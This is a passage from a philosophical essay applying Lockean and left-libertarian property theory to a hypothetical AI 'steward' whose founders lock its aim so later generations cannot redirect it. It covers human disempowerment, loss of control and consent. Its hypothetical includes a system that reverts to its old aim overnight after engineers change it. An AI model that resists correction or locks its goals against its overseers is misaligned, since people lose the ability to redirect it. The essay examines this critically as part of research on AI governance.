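This refutes the first premise of the builder's argument, because the proviso does apply to some things that people made. The founders now have no more authority over the steward's aim than the monk has over his old chair. A successor who found a way to rewrite the aim would not wrong the founders, though she would still have to leave other successors as good an opportunity as her own. But the successors have only a moral right to rewrite the aim, and they can't exercise it while the lock holds.

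The steward could stay out of the pool for a different reason. Steiner and Vallentyne distinguish resources from beings with moral standing, and for simplicity they assume those beings are agents. If an AI system were an agent in their sense, it would own itself, and Steiner holds that owners can't be owned. Successors who rewrote its aim might then wrong it. The proviso would still apply to the system, as it does to every other agent, so it could not simply keep all the farmland.

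### Conditional gifts and owners that never die

Owners can avoid the rule about bequests by making the gift while they are alive. Steiner and Vallentyne call this a *quasi-bequest*. For example, a woman might now give her friend a right to own her car that takes effect when she dies, if the friend is still alive. She immediately loses the power to sell the car and the freedom to destroy it. Since people could replace almost any real bequest with a quasi-bequest, Steiner and Vallentyne think that denying a right of bequest has little practical importance in most cases.

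The rule that a recipient must be alive when the giver dies matters more for someone who wants to fix a machine's aim for centuries. The founders could give the machine to their children but not to distant descendants. At 30 years to a generation, keeping the aim fixed for 300 years would take about ten such gifts. Suppose a founder gives her son the key on condition that he never uses it. Once she is dead, she has no right to enforce the condition. She could give that right to her daughter, but the daughter might release her brother from the condition. So the founder's instruction lasts only as long as living people choose to keep it, whereas an engineered lock doesn't depend on their cooperation.

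Companies, trusts and foundations can last indefinitely, and founders might use one to hold the steward. The trustees of a charitable trust invest its property and spend the returns while preserving the principal, and Lechterman says that perpetuity is the default in the United States. He reports that the number of American private foundations rose from 31,171 in 1985 to 92,990 in 2011, and that their inflation-adjusted assets grew from $95 billion to $641 billion. An AI company's founders could set up a trust whose terms forbid any change to the steward's aim.

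On the libertarian view, though, a trust can't have natural rights, because it doesn't make choices or have experiences. Living trustees, shareholders or beneficiaries must hold those rights. If the steward were the only trustee and no living person had a claim under the trust, nobody would own the steward, and it would be abandoned, like the monk's estate.

A trust with living trustees could keep the steward out of the pool indefinitely, but it couldn't keep an unlimited amount of land. Steiner and Vallentyne explain in a note that, strictly speaking, all ownership of natural resources lasts only while the proviso remains satisfied, even when the owner got them from someone else. If the first ten people in the 90-unit example held everything through a company, the company would still have to give up or pay for 60 units when the other 20 arrived, even though it never dies.

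### The system and its position

The founders may therefore be right about the machine itself. If they took no more than their share of nature, paid the people who helped them and passed the steward on through living owners, they may owe nobody a share in it. But the steward also decides what happens on every farm, and the founders didn't make the land.

If the founders put the steward to work on ten of their own plots on the island of 100, a successor who wants to grow barley can use one of the other ninety. If the steward then takes over all 100 plots, the successor can't grow barley anywhere. This can happen without any change to the steward's code. The founders already had the steward, and they have gained the power to decide how people use ninety more plots. We can call the land, energy and institutions whose use a system decides its *position*, as distinct from the system itself.

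Steiner and Vallentyne use an example to show why position matters under the proviso. Someone appropriates the whole world except for a small plot around each other person, but uses only a patch that nobody else wants. His ownership disadvantages the others even though his use does not, because they may not leave their plots without his permission. In one way the successors are worse off than the people on those plots, because once the founders are dead nobody is left to give permission. The founders can't avoid this objection by saying that they never claimed to own the fields, since Steiner and Vallentyne, like Mack, apply the proviso to use as well.

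Steiner's list of natural things includes "crowded and less crowded cyberspace locations", alongside rainfall and oil deposits. People built the networks, but a location often gets its value from what surrounds it. A shop in a city centre earns more than an identical shop in an empty field because of the people nearby, and its owner did little to put them there. Similarly, a system that runs every farm gets much of its power from the farms.

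Public institutions need a separate argument, because people made them. Locke describes English common land as the joint property of a country or parish, and says nobody may enclose any of it without the other commoners' consent (§35). Hospitals and courts are more like the parish common than like wilderness, so a group that hands them over to an AI system that nobody else can change has enclosed something that was not its own.

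Even if the founders' full ownership of the steward allows them to smash it, they may not lock it while it runs the farms, because that would leave other people no plot on which to decide anything. If the founders smashed it, those people could plant the ninety plots as they liked.

### The builder's best reply

The founders can answer that they never seized this position. Each farmer put the steward in charge of his own fields because it grew more food than he could, and the founders gave him something of equal value in return. Similarly, a restaurant that attracts every customer in town has not taken anything from the town. Steiner and Vallentyne assume that people may acquire rights without restriction through fair exchanges of this kind, and they think all libertarians assume the same.

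Nozick's footnote on the desert water hole also gives the founders some support. Nozick limits what the owner of the last water hole may charge, but says the case would be different if the owner's precautions had kept it from drying up. If the steward's farms keep producing after neglected farms fail, the founders can say that their care made the difference.

The reply about precautions covers only what the founders' care preserved. It may give the founders a claim to the extra grain, but most of the land would have been there without them. The reply about consent is stronger, but a farmer can hand over only the rights he has. If his title to a field depends on leaving newcomers a fair share, whoever gets control of the field from him holds it on the same condition, so the successors' claim against the steward's owners is as good as it would have been against the farmer. The successors also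 can't go elsewhere, as the restaurant's customers can.

Even so, the founders may be able to keep the position, because Steiner and Vallentyne accept compensation for an excess share and the founders have left their successors three times what they had themselves.

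## Whether wealth can make up for losing the power to redirect AI

The founders' payment resolves their successors' complaint only if the proviso protects things that wealth can replace. Mack (1995), in *The Self-Ownership Proviso*, defends a version that protects something that wealth cannot replace.

### The ring and the cage

His argument from the ring of people around a woman has four steps:

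1. The people in the ring own their bodies, so the woman may not push past them.
2. If they may stand where they are, they have done nothing to lose that protection.
3. So she may not leave, although nobody has touched her or claimed the ground.
4. That is implausible, so they may not stand there.

Roughly, Mack's proviso forbids severely disabling another person's *world-interactive powers*, her abilities to act on things outside her own body. She can't exercise these powers if her surroundings never respond to her, even if she still has her hands.

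Steiner and Vallentyne accept a limit on use but reject Mack's version, which he treats as part of self-ownership. They reply that the ring hasn't invaded the woman's body, so the limit must concern the ground around her. They also reject his view that a limit on use makes a separate limit on ownership unnecessary, and illustrate why with the case of a man who owns almost the whole world but uses only one patch of it.

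*The self-ownership proviso* (2018) argues against Mack, Edward Feser and Daniel Russell that the limit doesn't follow from self-ownership. Russell points out that some libertarians define the self broadly enough that self-ownership can't be separated from a right to control things outside the body. Even if Mack is wrong, the steward's successors can appeal to Steiner and Vallentyne, who accept a limit on use without deriving it from self-ownership.

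Mack's proviso protects powers rather than goods, as two of his cases show. In the first, Adam owns an island and lets Zelda come ashore, but he doesn't return her love, which she finds worse than death. Her welfare has collapsed, but she has no complaint in justice. In the second, Adam cages Zelda but is a devoted paternalist who follows whatever theory of her good the reader prefers, as long as being uncaged isn't the crucial part of it. Even if her life goes well by that theory, Adam wrongs her.

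Rodgers (2021), in *The Role of Nature in the Self-Ownership Proviso*, adapts another of the cases. Whenever Zelda is about to use something, Adam waves a wand that he rightfully owns and the thing flies out of reach. Adam has taken nothing that belonged to her. Even if he had a hot meal delivered to her every evening, she would still be unable to pick an apple.

Mack holds that Zelda has no claim to particular objects or to any share of them, so giving her a bigger share doesn't address her complaint. He allows that intact powers might be essential to a person's welfare, so that nobody could compensate her for losing them. Even then, he says, her lower welfare would not be what made the loss wrong. He also asks whether Nozick has given up the proviso by letting owners compensate the people they shut out. Nozick could reply that the proviso was always just a rule against making people worse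 off.

The founders can't use wealth to make up for violating Mack's proviso, but they may not have violated it. Mack says the proviso is fairly easy to satisfy, and that some social democracies could well satisfy it for nearly everyone. A would-be academic who can't find a post because too many others want one has no complaint, since she can adapt and do something else. As Rodgers explains, Mack presumes that a working market meets the proviso if it offers a person roughly the range of work that supporters of the market would predict for someone with her talents. A natural monopoly or an effective cartel can defeat this presumption.

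The steward has a monopoly on farming, power, medicine and investment. Whether this severely disables the successors depends on what they can still do. They can teach, build boats, write and play music, but they can't farm or start a clinic that is run differently. That is a serious loss, though less severe than confinement.

The founders could also meet Mack's proviso without giving anyone a say over the steward. They could reserve 20 of the island's 100 plots for anyone who wants to work them, bar the steward from those plots, and let it manage the other 80 with a fixed aim. Mack's proviso therefore supports giving people room to act better than it supports giving them a vote.

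### Five parts of the power to redirect

To identify what the founders withheld, we need to know what a power to redirect the steward would include. Suppose the successors' law lets parliament change the steward's aim by majority vote. People need five things for that right to have any effect, and the law can remain in force when any of them is missing.

| Part | What people need | How the legal right can survive without it |
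|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Enough people who know what the system does and what a change would do | Members may vote for any change, but nobody can tell them what it would cause |
| Reach | A way to get at the controls, such as machines, keys and passwords | The vote passes, but the founders destroyed the only key |
| Authority | A body whose orders the people at the controls accept | The law requires a council to confirm the vote, and nobody has appointed its members for 80 years |
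| Compliance | A system that takes on the change and keeps it | Engineers enter the new aim, and the system restores the old one overnight |
| Alternative | A way to keep people fed, warm and treated if the system stops | Parliament may switch the system off, but the cities would run out of food |

This is a working division for the steward case, and others are possible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a similar but shorter list. They count permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe in its own right, one that could happen while people survive and prosper. They say that handing decisions to AI isn't by itself permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

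The lowest score among the five parts is a better guide than the average, at least for changing a system that people go on using. If the successors scored 1 on four parts and 0 on compliance, their average would be 0.8, but they still couldn't change the steward's aim.

*Understanding* can fail simply because a system does too much. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI systems to work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to oversee closely. They also describe how *authority* could become merely formal. A state funded by taxes on AI profits rather than on its citizens' wages has little reason to represent those citizens, so a parliament could keep all its formal powers and stop answering to the people who elect it.

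*Compliance* can fail by design, as with the steward, or by accident. According to the security association ASIS, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that regaining control of a system nobody controls could be expensive or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely such a loss of control is, and some call it implausible.

An *alternative* takes time as well as equipment. If the granaries hold food for 30 days and people need 90 days to get the farms working by hand, switching off the steward would cause 60 days of famine, even though parliament has the right to do it.

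The successors also cannot count on the steward to help them build its replacement. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses ways for the United States to guarantee that its AI systems will respect principles such as state sovereignty. One is to build a system that helps develop a later system only if the later one carries the same guarantee. If the founders gave the steward a similar rule, any replacement it helped design would also have the founders' aim.

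A good enough alternative can partly make up for losing the other parts of the power to redirect AI. If people have a second set of farms that the steward doesn't control, they can leave the steward running and ignore it. They don't need to understand it or reach its controls, as long as it leaves those farms alone.

### The argument in four steps

Each premise in the following argument for leaving successors some control over the steward draws on published work, but the combination is an application of that work to AI.

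1. The proviso protects people's opportunities to pursue their own ends.
2. Where AI systems decide how most resources are used, those opportunities depend on what the systems aim at.
3. Goods that people receive under somebody else's fixed plan don't fully replace those opportunities.
4. So whoever builds such systems must leave later people some capacity to redirect them.

Anyone who reads the proviso as a rule about living standards will reject the first premise. Steiner and Vallentyne come closer to accepting it, because all three of their measures compare opportunities to use resources, but they don't say that the opportunities must serve ends the user has chosen. Mack (2010), in *The Natural Right of Property*, comes closer still. He argues that people have a right, which they don't have to acquire, not to be prevented from making outside things their own or from exercising "discretionary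 control" over what they have made their own. But this right covers control of one's own property, such as a field, and doesn't extend to running the whole economy together with everybody else.

Kulveit and colleagues give the best support for the second premise. They point out that people now steer the economy explicitly, by boycotting companies, striking and voting, but mostly implicitly, because the economy depends on them as workers and consumers. Wages account for about 60 per cent of US output and consumer spending for about 70 per cent. A shop reliably has coffee because its customers have money, and they have money mainly because other people need their work. If AI systems do the work, strikes no longer threaten anybody, and people's spending shapes production only as far as someone gives them money to spend.

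Kulveit and colleagues use the term *relative disempowerment* for a future in which people stay rich, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but have less and less say over the economy. They call this an enormous loss even if nobody lives worse than today, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards the ends it chose. The steward's successors are in much the same position. However, the people in *Gradual Disempowerment* lose influence through competition, without anyone locking a system, and the paper doesn't discuss what builders owe under a theory of property.

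The second premise holds only as far as the systems' control extends. If a steward ran only a few of the island's plots, successors with other plans could use the rest. The premise also depends on how narrow the systems' aim is. An instruction to grow whatever each field's tenant orders could stay fixed for a thousand years, and every tenant could still choose what to grow.

The founders must therefore leave their successors some capacity to redirect the steward, unless they leave enough resources outside its control or give it an aim that lets people pursue very different ends. This exception is narrower than it looks, because some ends require a collective decision. Suppose the successors want a quarter of the country to return to wild land. No tenant can achieve this by choosing what to grow in her own field, and an aim that let the successors decide such questions together would amount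 to a power to redirect the steward.

The nearest published argument about what later generations are owed in AI does not reach the third premise. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) argues that citizens have a claim to AI because it draws on public knowledge, which people produced together. From this it derives a duty to give people fair access now and a duty to protect the environment and infrastructure that later people will need. An AI steward that everyone could use and that ran on clean power would appear to satisfy both duties.

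### Forests, plastic trees and the third premise

Economists and philosophers have argued about a claim close to the third premise, in a dispute over whether machines and money can replace nature. The economist Robert Solow held that the living owe later people a general capacity to live as well as people do now, rather than any particular object. A generation may therefore use up a resource if it invests enough in substitutes. If he is right, and control over AI is one asset among many, the founders have done far more than they had to.

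Barry denies that natural capital is fully interchangeable with other capital. He imagines people who are happy to walk on astroturf among plastic trees while electronic birds sing, and he thinks something horrible must have happened to them if they don't miss the real things. Part of his objection is that treating nature solely as something to exploit is wrong in itself. That part doesn't support a complaint by successors who lose the power to redirect AI, since removing a human power to decide isn't a wrong against nature.

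Clark (2020), in *Neutrality, nature, and intergenerational justice*, makes an argument that applies better here. She imagines a Horrible World that has lost the rivers, forests and species that many present pursuits need. Its people have technology that meets all their basic biological needs, institutions that are otherwise just, and an adequate range of things to do with their lives. They are about as well placed as the steward's successors. Clark asks whether they have a complaint of justice.

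Rawls's theory seems to imply that they don't. Rawls compares people by the resources that are useful for almost any plan of life, such as income and basic liberties, so that the state doesn't favour one way of living over another. A forest isn't useful for every plan, so it isn't one of these resources. Clark keeps Rawls's aim of letting people design their own lives, but argues that this aim leads to the opposite conclusion.

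Her argument rests on the difference between making a pursuit unpopular and making it impossible. Someone who wants to live as a samurai today will find it hard and look odd, but can still have a sword made and look for others to join. Someone who wants to watch birds after the last bird has died can't do it at all, and an extinct species can't come back the way a custom can. People who destroy what a pursuit requires decide in advance what kinds of life others can choose, which Rawls's neutrality was meant to prevent.

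Suppose a community votes fairly each year to clear one acre of a 100-acre forest, first for a basketball factory, then for a museum, and so on. After 50 years only 50 acres are left, though no single vote looks unjust. Clark cites the political theorist Elizabeth Ellis, who notes that a victory for development is permanent while a victory for conservation lasts only until the next vote. Locking an AI system is lopsided in the same way, because later generations can still lock a system that was left changeable but cannot unlock one that was locked.

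Clark also holds that everyone alive may agree unanimously to stop exploring space and build basketball courts instead, because later people could reverse the choice. She denies that they may agree to destroy something irreplaceable, however sincere the vote. By this reasoning, the founders may agree unanimously to build the steward, but not to lock it.

The parallel is imperfect because the birds in the Horrible World are gone, while the land under the steward still exists and could return to marsh within decades if the system allowed it. Clark is concerned with resources that no longer exist, so applying the argument here requires the further claim that a resource nobody can ever get released is as good as gone. For someone who wants to live beside a marsh, the two losses seem equally final.

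She also leaves open how broadly to describe a pursuit. If it is as broad as being outdoors, hardly anyone could ever make it impossible, but if it is as narrow as skiing on real snow at one resort, the living would owe later people far too much. She suspects that the right level lies in between. The successors' loss can also be described at different levels. They can still take part in public life by arguing, voting and marching, but they can't decide together how much of their country stays wild. This second description seems to be at about the level Clark has in mind.

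Clark gives a reason to accept the third premise, but no way to measure how far wealth falls short. Mack doubts that such comparisons are possible, and asks how many microchips equal a hectare of rice paddy. If each successor would gladly give up her say over the steward for another 40 units, a follower of Solow would conclude that the founders should add 40 units and keep the lock. Clark could answer that some pursuits must stay possible whatever people would accept in exchange for them, since we can't infer what the next generation will want from what this one would accept.

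### Successors who are content

Even if the successors like the steward, and in a few generations nobody wants to change it, their contentment would not make up for losing the power to do so. Barry's plastic trees are one argument for this, but Locke gives a better one in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. He imagines a man who is carried, fast asleep, into a room with someone he longs to see, and locked in. The man wakes, is delighted with the company and stays willingly, but he isn't free to leave, and he will find that out if he tires of the company.

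The founders' defenders can fairly point out, though, that the locked door matters less to the man because he is enjoying himself. If no generation would ever want to redirect the steward, the successors have lost a power that none of them would have used, and their complaint is slight.

But the founders must be right about every generation. If each generation has only a one in ten chance of badly wanting a change, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the next ten will is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

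Contentment might also show that people have accepted the steward, but whether going along with an inherited arrangement counts as consent is a separate question.

### A power that nobody had before

The founders may object that no earlier generation could redirect an AI system, so they can't have deprived anyone of the power to do it. One of Mack's cases supports this objection. Adam has saved an island from vanishing into the sea by building walls and planting trees, and he owns all of it. Zelda, shipwrecked through no fault of her own, struggles towards the shore, but he refuses to let her land. Mack judges that Adam hasn't broken the proviso, however badly he has behaved.

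Rodgers agrees for two reasons. The island would not exist without Adam, and a right to land on it would give Zelda a claim on his labour. He extends the point to Eve, who is stranded in a sudden ice age. Dozens of spaceships arrive, and their owners set up a market around her but refuse to hire her. She is as shut out as anyone facing a cartel, but Rodgers thinks the owners haven't broken the proviso either, since the ships exist only because others built them.

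Mack quotes a similar point from John Stuart Mill, who thought it no hardship to be excluded from what others have produced, but some hardship to be born and find all of nature's gifts already taken. On this view, the successors have no complaint about a machine they would not otherwise have had.

Mill's second point favours the successors, because the founders didn't make the farmland. Earlier generations couldn't redirect an AI system, but they could decide what to grow, which valleys to flood and how many hospitals to build. The founders inherited those powers and didn't pass them on. The steward would be like Adam's island if it farmed only land that the founders had reclaimed from the sea and that would flood again without them.

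In cases like this, Rodgers argues, we can know whether someone has disabled a person's powers only by asking how responsive the world would be to them if there were no private property. In one of his examples, food is so plentiful that Eve can feed herself in a few moments a day. Adam then arrives and uses his wand to make unclaimed food roll away from her, so that she must work 60 hours a week to live as long and healthily as before. Rodgers expects readers to find this wrong. In a second example, food is naturally that hard to catch, and Adam merely watches. Eve is equally badly off in both examples, but Adam wrongs her only in the first.

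The steward case reverses the first, since the successors get far more for far less work. But the rest of the economy no longer responds to what they want done with it. Compared with unowned nature, they have gained about 295 units of living standard and lost most of the choice about how to use the land. Rodgers's test identifies both changes but gives no way to weigh them, and he admits that he can't specify how much responsiveness people must preserve.

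### The price of one vote

Control over the steward would be collective, and any one person's part in it would be tiny. Suppose there are ten million successors, and nine million of them want a change that would be worth 10 units to each. Even if we generously put the chance that a single vote decides the matter at one in ten million, a successor who loses her vote loses

10 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.000001 units.

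The founders gave her 200 more than they had themselves, so they seem to have compensated her many times over.

The sum is wrong because it values each vote as though everyone else kept theirs. Over ten million people, it counts a total loss of 10 units. But the nine million who wanted the change have together lost 90 million units, and the net loss is that amount minus whatever harm the change would have done to the other million.

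The woman in the ring could be cheated in the same way. Each person around her occupies perhaps half a metre of ground, and separate payments for each piece would never add up to what being able to leave is worth to her. Mack observes that many owners can jointly break his proviso although none does so alone, much as small emissions add up to pollution. He admits that it is then hard to say who is to blame and who must change. If twenty companies each locked a system that ran a twentieth of the farms, each could truthfully say that it had left most of the land alone.

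However, correcting the sum doesn't defeat the objection. Each of the nine million loses the change she would otherwise have had, which is worth 10 units, but the founders gave her 200. If opportunities have prices and the price of this one is 10 units, Steiner and Vallentyne's principles allow the founders to keep the lock.

The provisos that require the most of the founders also let them compensate their successors with wealth. Mack's doesn't, but it requires little more than leaving people room to act. An argument that successors must have the power to redirect the steward, however wealthy they are, therefore has to combine a generous account of what people are owed with the view that wealth can't replace some of it. Clark combines the two for forests and rivers. Doing the same for economies isn't obviously unreasonable, but libertarians who accept the proviso aren't committed to it.

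### When later people misuse control

Later people might use their control to order the steward to conquer others or starve a minority. The founders could say that locking in a decent aim protects everyone from this.

Suppose each generation, including the founders', has a one-in-fifty chance of choosing a terrible aim for the steward, and that twenty generations will live with the steward. If the founders lock in their aim, there is a one-in-fifty chance that all twenty generations live under a terrible aim, an average of 20 × 1/50 = 0.4 bad generations. If each generation can instead choose afresh and undo the last one's mistake, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one chooses a terrible aim, but the average is still 0.4. On these figures, locking the aim leaves the expected harm unchanged but concentrates it in one long disaster that nobody can end.

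The founders can change the result by showing that they are less likely to err than their successors, though most generations probably believe this of themselves. Or they can point out that some mistakes can't be undone. If a later generation could use the steward to wipe everyone out, the lock has an advantage that the successors' defenders should concede.

*Demonstrating Restraint* notes that a method for fixing good principles in AI systems indefinitely could also fix badly chosen or malicious ones. It adds that such a method deliberately prevents people from changing a system's goals, though safety researchers often consider the ability to change them necessary for reducing accidents.

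The proviso also limits later generations. When the second generation redirects the steward, it decides how people use the farms and rivers, just as the founders did, so the four-step argument applies to it too, with the third generation as the "later people". Like a tenant for life, the second generation must hand on as much capacity to redirect the steward as it received. So the founders can't justify a lock by warning that a later generation might impose one, since the proviso forbids either generation from doing so.

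The generation that builds the steward could perhaps permanently require it to refuse any order that would leave a later generation unable to change the steward. Their successors would lose only an option that none of them had a right to use. The same reasoning would cover an order to starve a minority. But somebody has to judge, centuries later, whether a particular order falls under the rule. If the steward judges and nobody can overrule it, the living can't give any order that it mistakes for a forbidden one.

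## Consent, inheritance and inherited rule

Under most versions of the proviso, the founders could make up for the power they withheld by leaving enough wealth. But Locke also held that nobody can come under another person's political power without consenting to it, and the steward's successors never expressly agreed to live under it. They may have agreed tacitly by staying, but whether staying counts as agreement depends on what else they could have done, which depends on what the founders left them. So the proviso may require that successors have some control over the steward, or an alternative to living under it, however rich they are.

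### What a father can bind

In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke argues that a promise binds only the person who makes it. A father "cannot, by any compact whatsoever, bind his children or posterity", because a grown son is as free as his father was (§116). Locke is answering people who think that everyone is born a subject because our ancestors gave up our natural liberty along with their own.

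In the same paragraph, Locke restores much of the power to bind children that he has just denied fathers. A father owns his land, so he may make membership in his commonwealth a condition of holding it. Locke has already said that heirs who want their ancestors' estates must accept the ancestors' terms (§73). He doesn't think this gives fathers any special authority, since a Frenchman could get the same hold over an Englishman by promising to leave him an estate.

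Locke is strictly consistent, because the father's condition binds the land and the son can refuse to inherit it. But a son who refuses needs somewhere else to live. Suppose a father on the island of 100 plots leaves his ten plots to his son on condition that the son obeys the steward. If the other ninety plots are open, the son can refuse and farm elsewhere. If every father attaches the same condition, the son must obey or leave the island, and the fathers together have bound their sons, which Locke says no father can do.

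On readings of the proviso that give each newcomer a share, part of the father's land was never his to attach conditions to.

Locke relies on open land elsewhere in the chapter. He points out that people have often left the governments they were born under, and that small commonwealths multiplied "as long as there was room enough" (§115). He counts even a week's lodging or a journey on the highway as tacit consent (§119). But this consent binds a person only while he enjoys the land. He may give up his possessions and start a new commonwealth wherever he finds a place "free and unpossessed" (§121). An express promise, by contrast, binds him for life. If the founders swore to obey the steward, Locke would hold them to their promise and leave their successors free to go, but there would be no free land for the successors to settle. Locke's account of tacit consent needs spare land for the same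 reason as his account of property, and both face problems when none is left.

Locke also makes an exception for rule that began in conquest. Kendrick (2011) notes in *The Lockean Rights of Bequest and Inheritance* that Locke denies that the heirs of a conquered people submit to the conqueror by inheriting their estates, and that it isn't immediately clear why inheriting implies consent in one case but not the other. Locke's reason seems to be that the ancestors of the conquered never agreed to the government (§192). This distinction favours the founders, who built the steward willingly, but it fits badly with §116. Suppose the people of one valley chose the steward and then forced it on the next valley. Heirs in the second valley could keep their fields and ignore the steward, while heirs in the first could not, although none of the heirs had agreed to anything.

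### Hume's ship and Otsuka's repair

The Scottish philosopher David Hume denied that staying in a country shows consent to its government. He argued that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave. In a passage that Otsuka quotes, Hume compares the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man's staying aboard does not show that he consents to the captain's rule, because he could leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning.

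The peasant has other countries to go to but can't afford the journey. The steward's successors, with a living standard of 300, could afford almost any journey, but the steward runs the farms and power stations everywhere they could go.

Otsuka accepts Hume's objection to Locke's theory and tries to repair it. He keeps the theory's strictest premise, that a government has authority over a person only if she gives free, rational and informed consent. Staying under a government can express that consent if she had a real alternative, which his version of the proviso is meant to supply. Anyone who rejects every existing government could acquire a fair share of land outside those governments' jurisdiction and make her own laws there. If no ungoverned land remains, she may secede. Otsuka calls the smallest such territory, a society of one, a "monity", according to a review of his book in Notre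 Dame Philosophical Reviews.

Otsuka admits that this doesn't fully answer Hume. Many people would find life alone far worse than life in society, however much land they had, so their staying would still be little evidence of consent. People also need a wide choice of societies that differ in politics, culture and town or country life to suit what attracts them, and enough resources to move between them and do well there. Equal shares would provide the resources but not the variety, so Otsuka would also divide political power among self-governing towns and regions.

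Otsuka applies the same conditions to laws inherited from earlier generations. According to Bertram (2004), in *If the past is another country, how about a declaration of independence?*, Otsuka holds that earlier generations can bind later ones if and only if the later ones tacitly consent, and that residence counts as consent only among people who have fair shares and a real choice of societies. Otsuka treats the problem of inherited laws as a further reason to share resources equally.

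None of these writers discusses the steward, but wealth alone wouldn't satisfy Otsuka's conditions in its case. The founders have given their successors the means to move but no other society to move to. Raising the living standard from 300 to 600 wouldn't help, because the extra wealth couldn't buy them one. To meet the conditions, the founders would have to leave part of the world outside the steward's control or leave the steward open to change.

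### The objection that no government passes

Bertram raises the worry that if consent demands this much, perhaps authority doesn't rest on consent. In a comment on Bertram's post, the political theorist Jacob Levy argues that no actual state could pass the test, so either no state is legitimate or the consent theory is wrong. He leans towards the second answer. The founders could use this argument to say that their steward is no worse than any existing government.

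Otsuka himself needs some rule that nobody has agreed to. He gives a governing body over all his small societies the job of keeping the peace between them and protecting each person's share. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he justifies this body by the "disorder and chaos" that would follow without it, not by consent. The founders might propose the steward for this role, but Otsuka's reason covers only an AI system that guards borders and shares, not one that also decides what every field grows.

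Another argument for control doesn't depend on individual consent. Lechterman sets out the view that people should govern themselves together even if a benevolent despot or a supercomputer would reach fairer decisions. The philosopher Jake Zuehl explains that people without such control can't see themselves in the decisions that shape their lives, and live in their own society like guests in a hotel. On this view, the steward's successors lack something important even though they are very well provided for.

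Lechterman thinks this argument doesn't rule out charitable trusts, although they carry out dead people's wishes. They supply only part of the money for good causes, most of them have little to do with basic rights and opportunities, and a legislature can override them. None of this is true of the steward. The argument from self-government doesn't use the proviso, so someone could accept the argument and still believe that the founders owed their successors nothing under a theory of property.

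### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, thought that inherited rule needed a time limit and tried to calculate it. In his 1789 *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, he asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He answered no, because "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that the living may use the earth and its produce but may not run it down or destroy it. His calculation was unusual, but Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, describes much of the letter as commonplace for its time and links Jefferson's view of the earth as a common stock to the natural-law writers of the previous century.

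Jefferson begins by imagining a generation whose members are all born on one day, come of age at 21 and die together 34 years later. At 21 they may take on debts for 34 years, at 22 for 33 years, and at 54 for only one. If they could borrow for longer, they could use up the harvests of later generations, and the land would belong to the dead.

Real generations overlap, so Jefferson turns to the French naturalist Buffon's table of deaths. In a population that fits the table, half the adults alive at any given time will be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounds this up to 19 years, after which most of those who made an agreement will be dead.

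Jefferson illustrates the rule with an imaginary loan. Suppose that Louis XV and his contemporaries borrow from Genoa, spend the money on food and drink, and agree to pay no interest for 19 years and then 12.5 per cent a year forever. (If interest at 5 per cent went unpaid for 19 years, the debt would grow until the yearly interest was about 12.5 per cent of the original loan.) He says the next generation owes nothing, because its right to the soil comes from nature and not from its predecessors.

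Jefferson applies the same limit to constitutions and laws. If anyone enforces them after 19 years, "it is an act of force and not of right." He extends the principle to perpetual monopolies in commerce, the arts and the sciences, so it would clearly cover the steward. The founders could set the steward's aim for 19 years, or somewhat longer now that people live longer, but not permanently.

The rule is less fair to young adults than it looks. Jefferson's model population has 348,417 adults, and 10,675 people turn 21 each year. Ten years after a law passes, nearly three adults in ten had no part in making it, and they may have to live under it for another nine years. Bertram reports that Otsuka makes this objection. It is one reason Otsuka prefers to rely on real alternatives, which can be open to each person from the day she comes of age.

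James Madison's reply to Jefferson gives the founders a better defence than anything in Locke. According to *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution*, Madison argued that if the earth is nature's gift to the living, they have title to it only in its natural state. Improvements made by the dead place an obligation on the living who benefit from them, and the living can meet it only by carrying out the wishes of the dead. On this view, the successors owe the founders obedience in return for the extra 200.

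But Madison's charge falls on people who *take* the benefit, and the successors can't decline it while the steward runs every farm. The charge also doesn't apply to the soil, which the successors hold free of it by Madison's own account. The wishes of the dead can also conflict. If one generation drained a marsh and asked for wheat to grow there for ever, and the next built sea walls on condition that the marsh be restored, the living couldn't meet both obligations.

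### Whether the steward rules anyone

The founders may answer that these arguments apply to governments, while the steward is only a machine that grows food and treats the sick. On this view, installing it requires no more consent from the people it serves than installing a water pump does.

The difference shows when someone refuses. Suppose Clara, one of the successors, blocks the drains on her field because she wants it to flood. If the steward stops delivering grain to her, it is acting like a supplier who drives a hard bargain, and she has a complaint mainly if she has no other supplier. If it keeps clearing the drains whatever she does, it is exercising power over her land. Locke says that a government has direct jurisdiction only over land, and that its jurisdiction over a person who has consented only tacitly comes through the land he lives on (§121). By that standard, a steward that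 keeps clearing the drains governs Clara's field.

The AI system governs on behalf of the founders, since it applies the aim they chose within the laws of their day. In one respect this is worse than inheriting a king, because a king's heir may have different views from his father and courtiers can try to persuade him.

### Voice and exit

People who dislike an arrangement can try to change it or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit. In the steward case, voice means being able to redirect the steward itself, and exit means being able to live without it or under another system.

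For a real exit, people need, besides land, farms and energy that the steward doesn't run, enough computing power to operate a system of their own, and people who know how to build or adapt one. The founders could easily supply some of this, because copying the steward's software takes almost nothing from the people who stay. But the leavers would have to be able to change the copy's aim, because otherwise they would still live under the aim the founders fixed.

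Staying shows consent only if the alternative is good enough. If leaving means living at 5, the level of people with nothing but raw nature, then a successor who stays at 300 shows only that she doesn't want to be destitute. If a few thousand leavers could expect 150 under a system whose aim they chose, her staying would be much stronger evidence of consent. Otsuka gives no figure for how good the alternative must be, but the successors in the original case would fall below any defensible minimum if they left.

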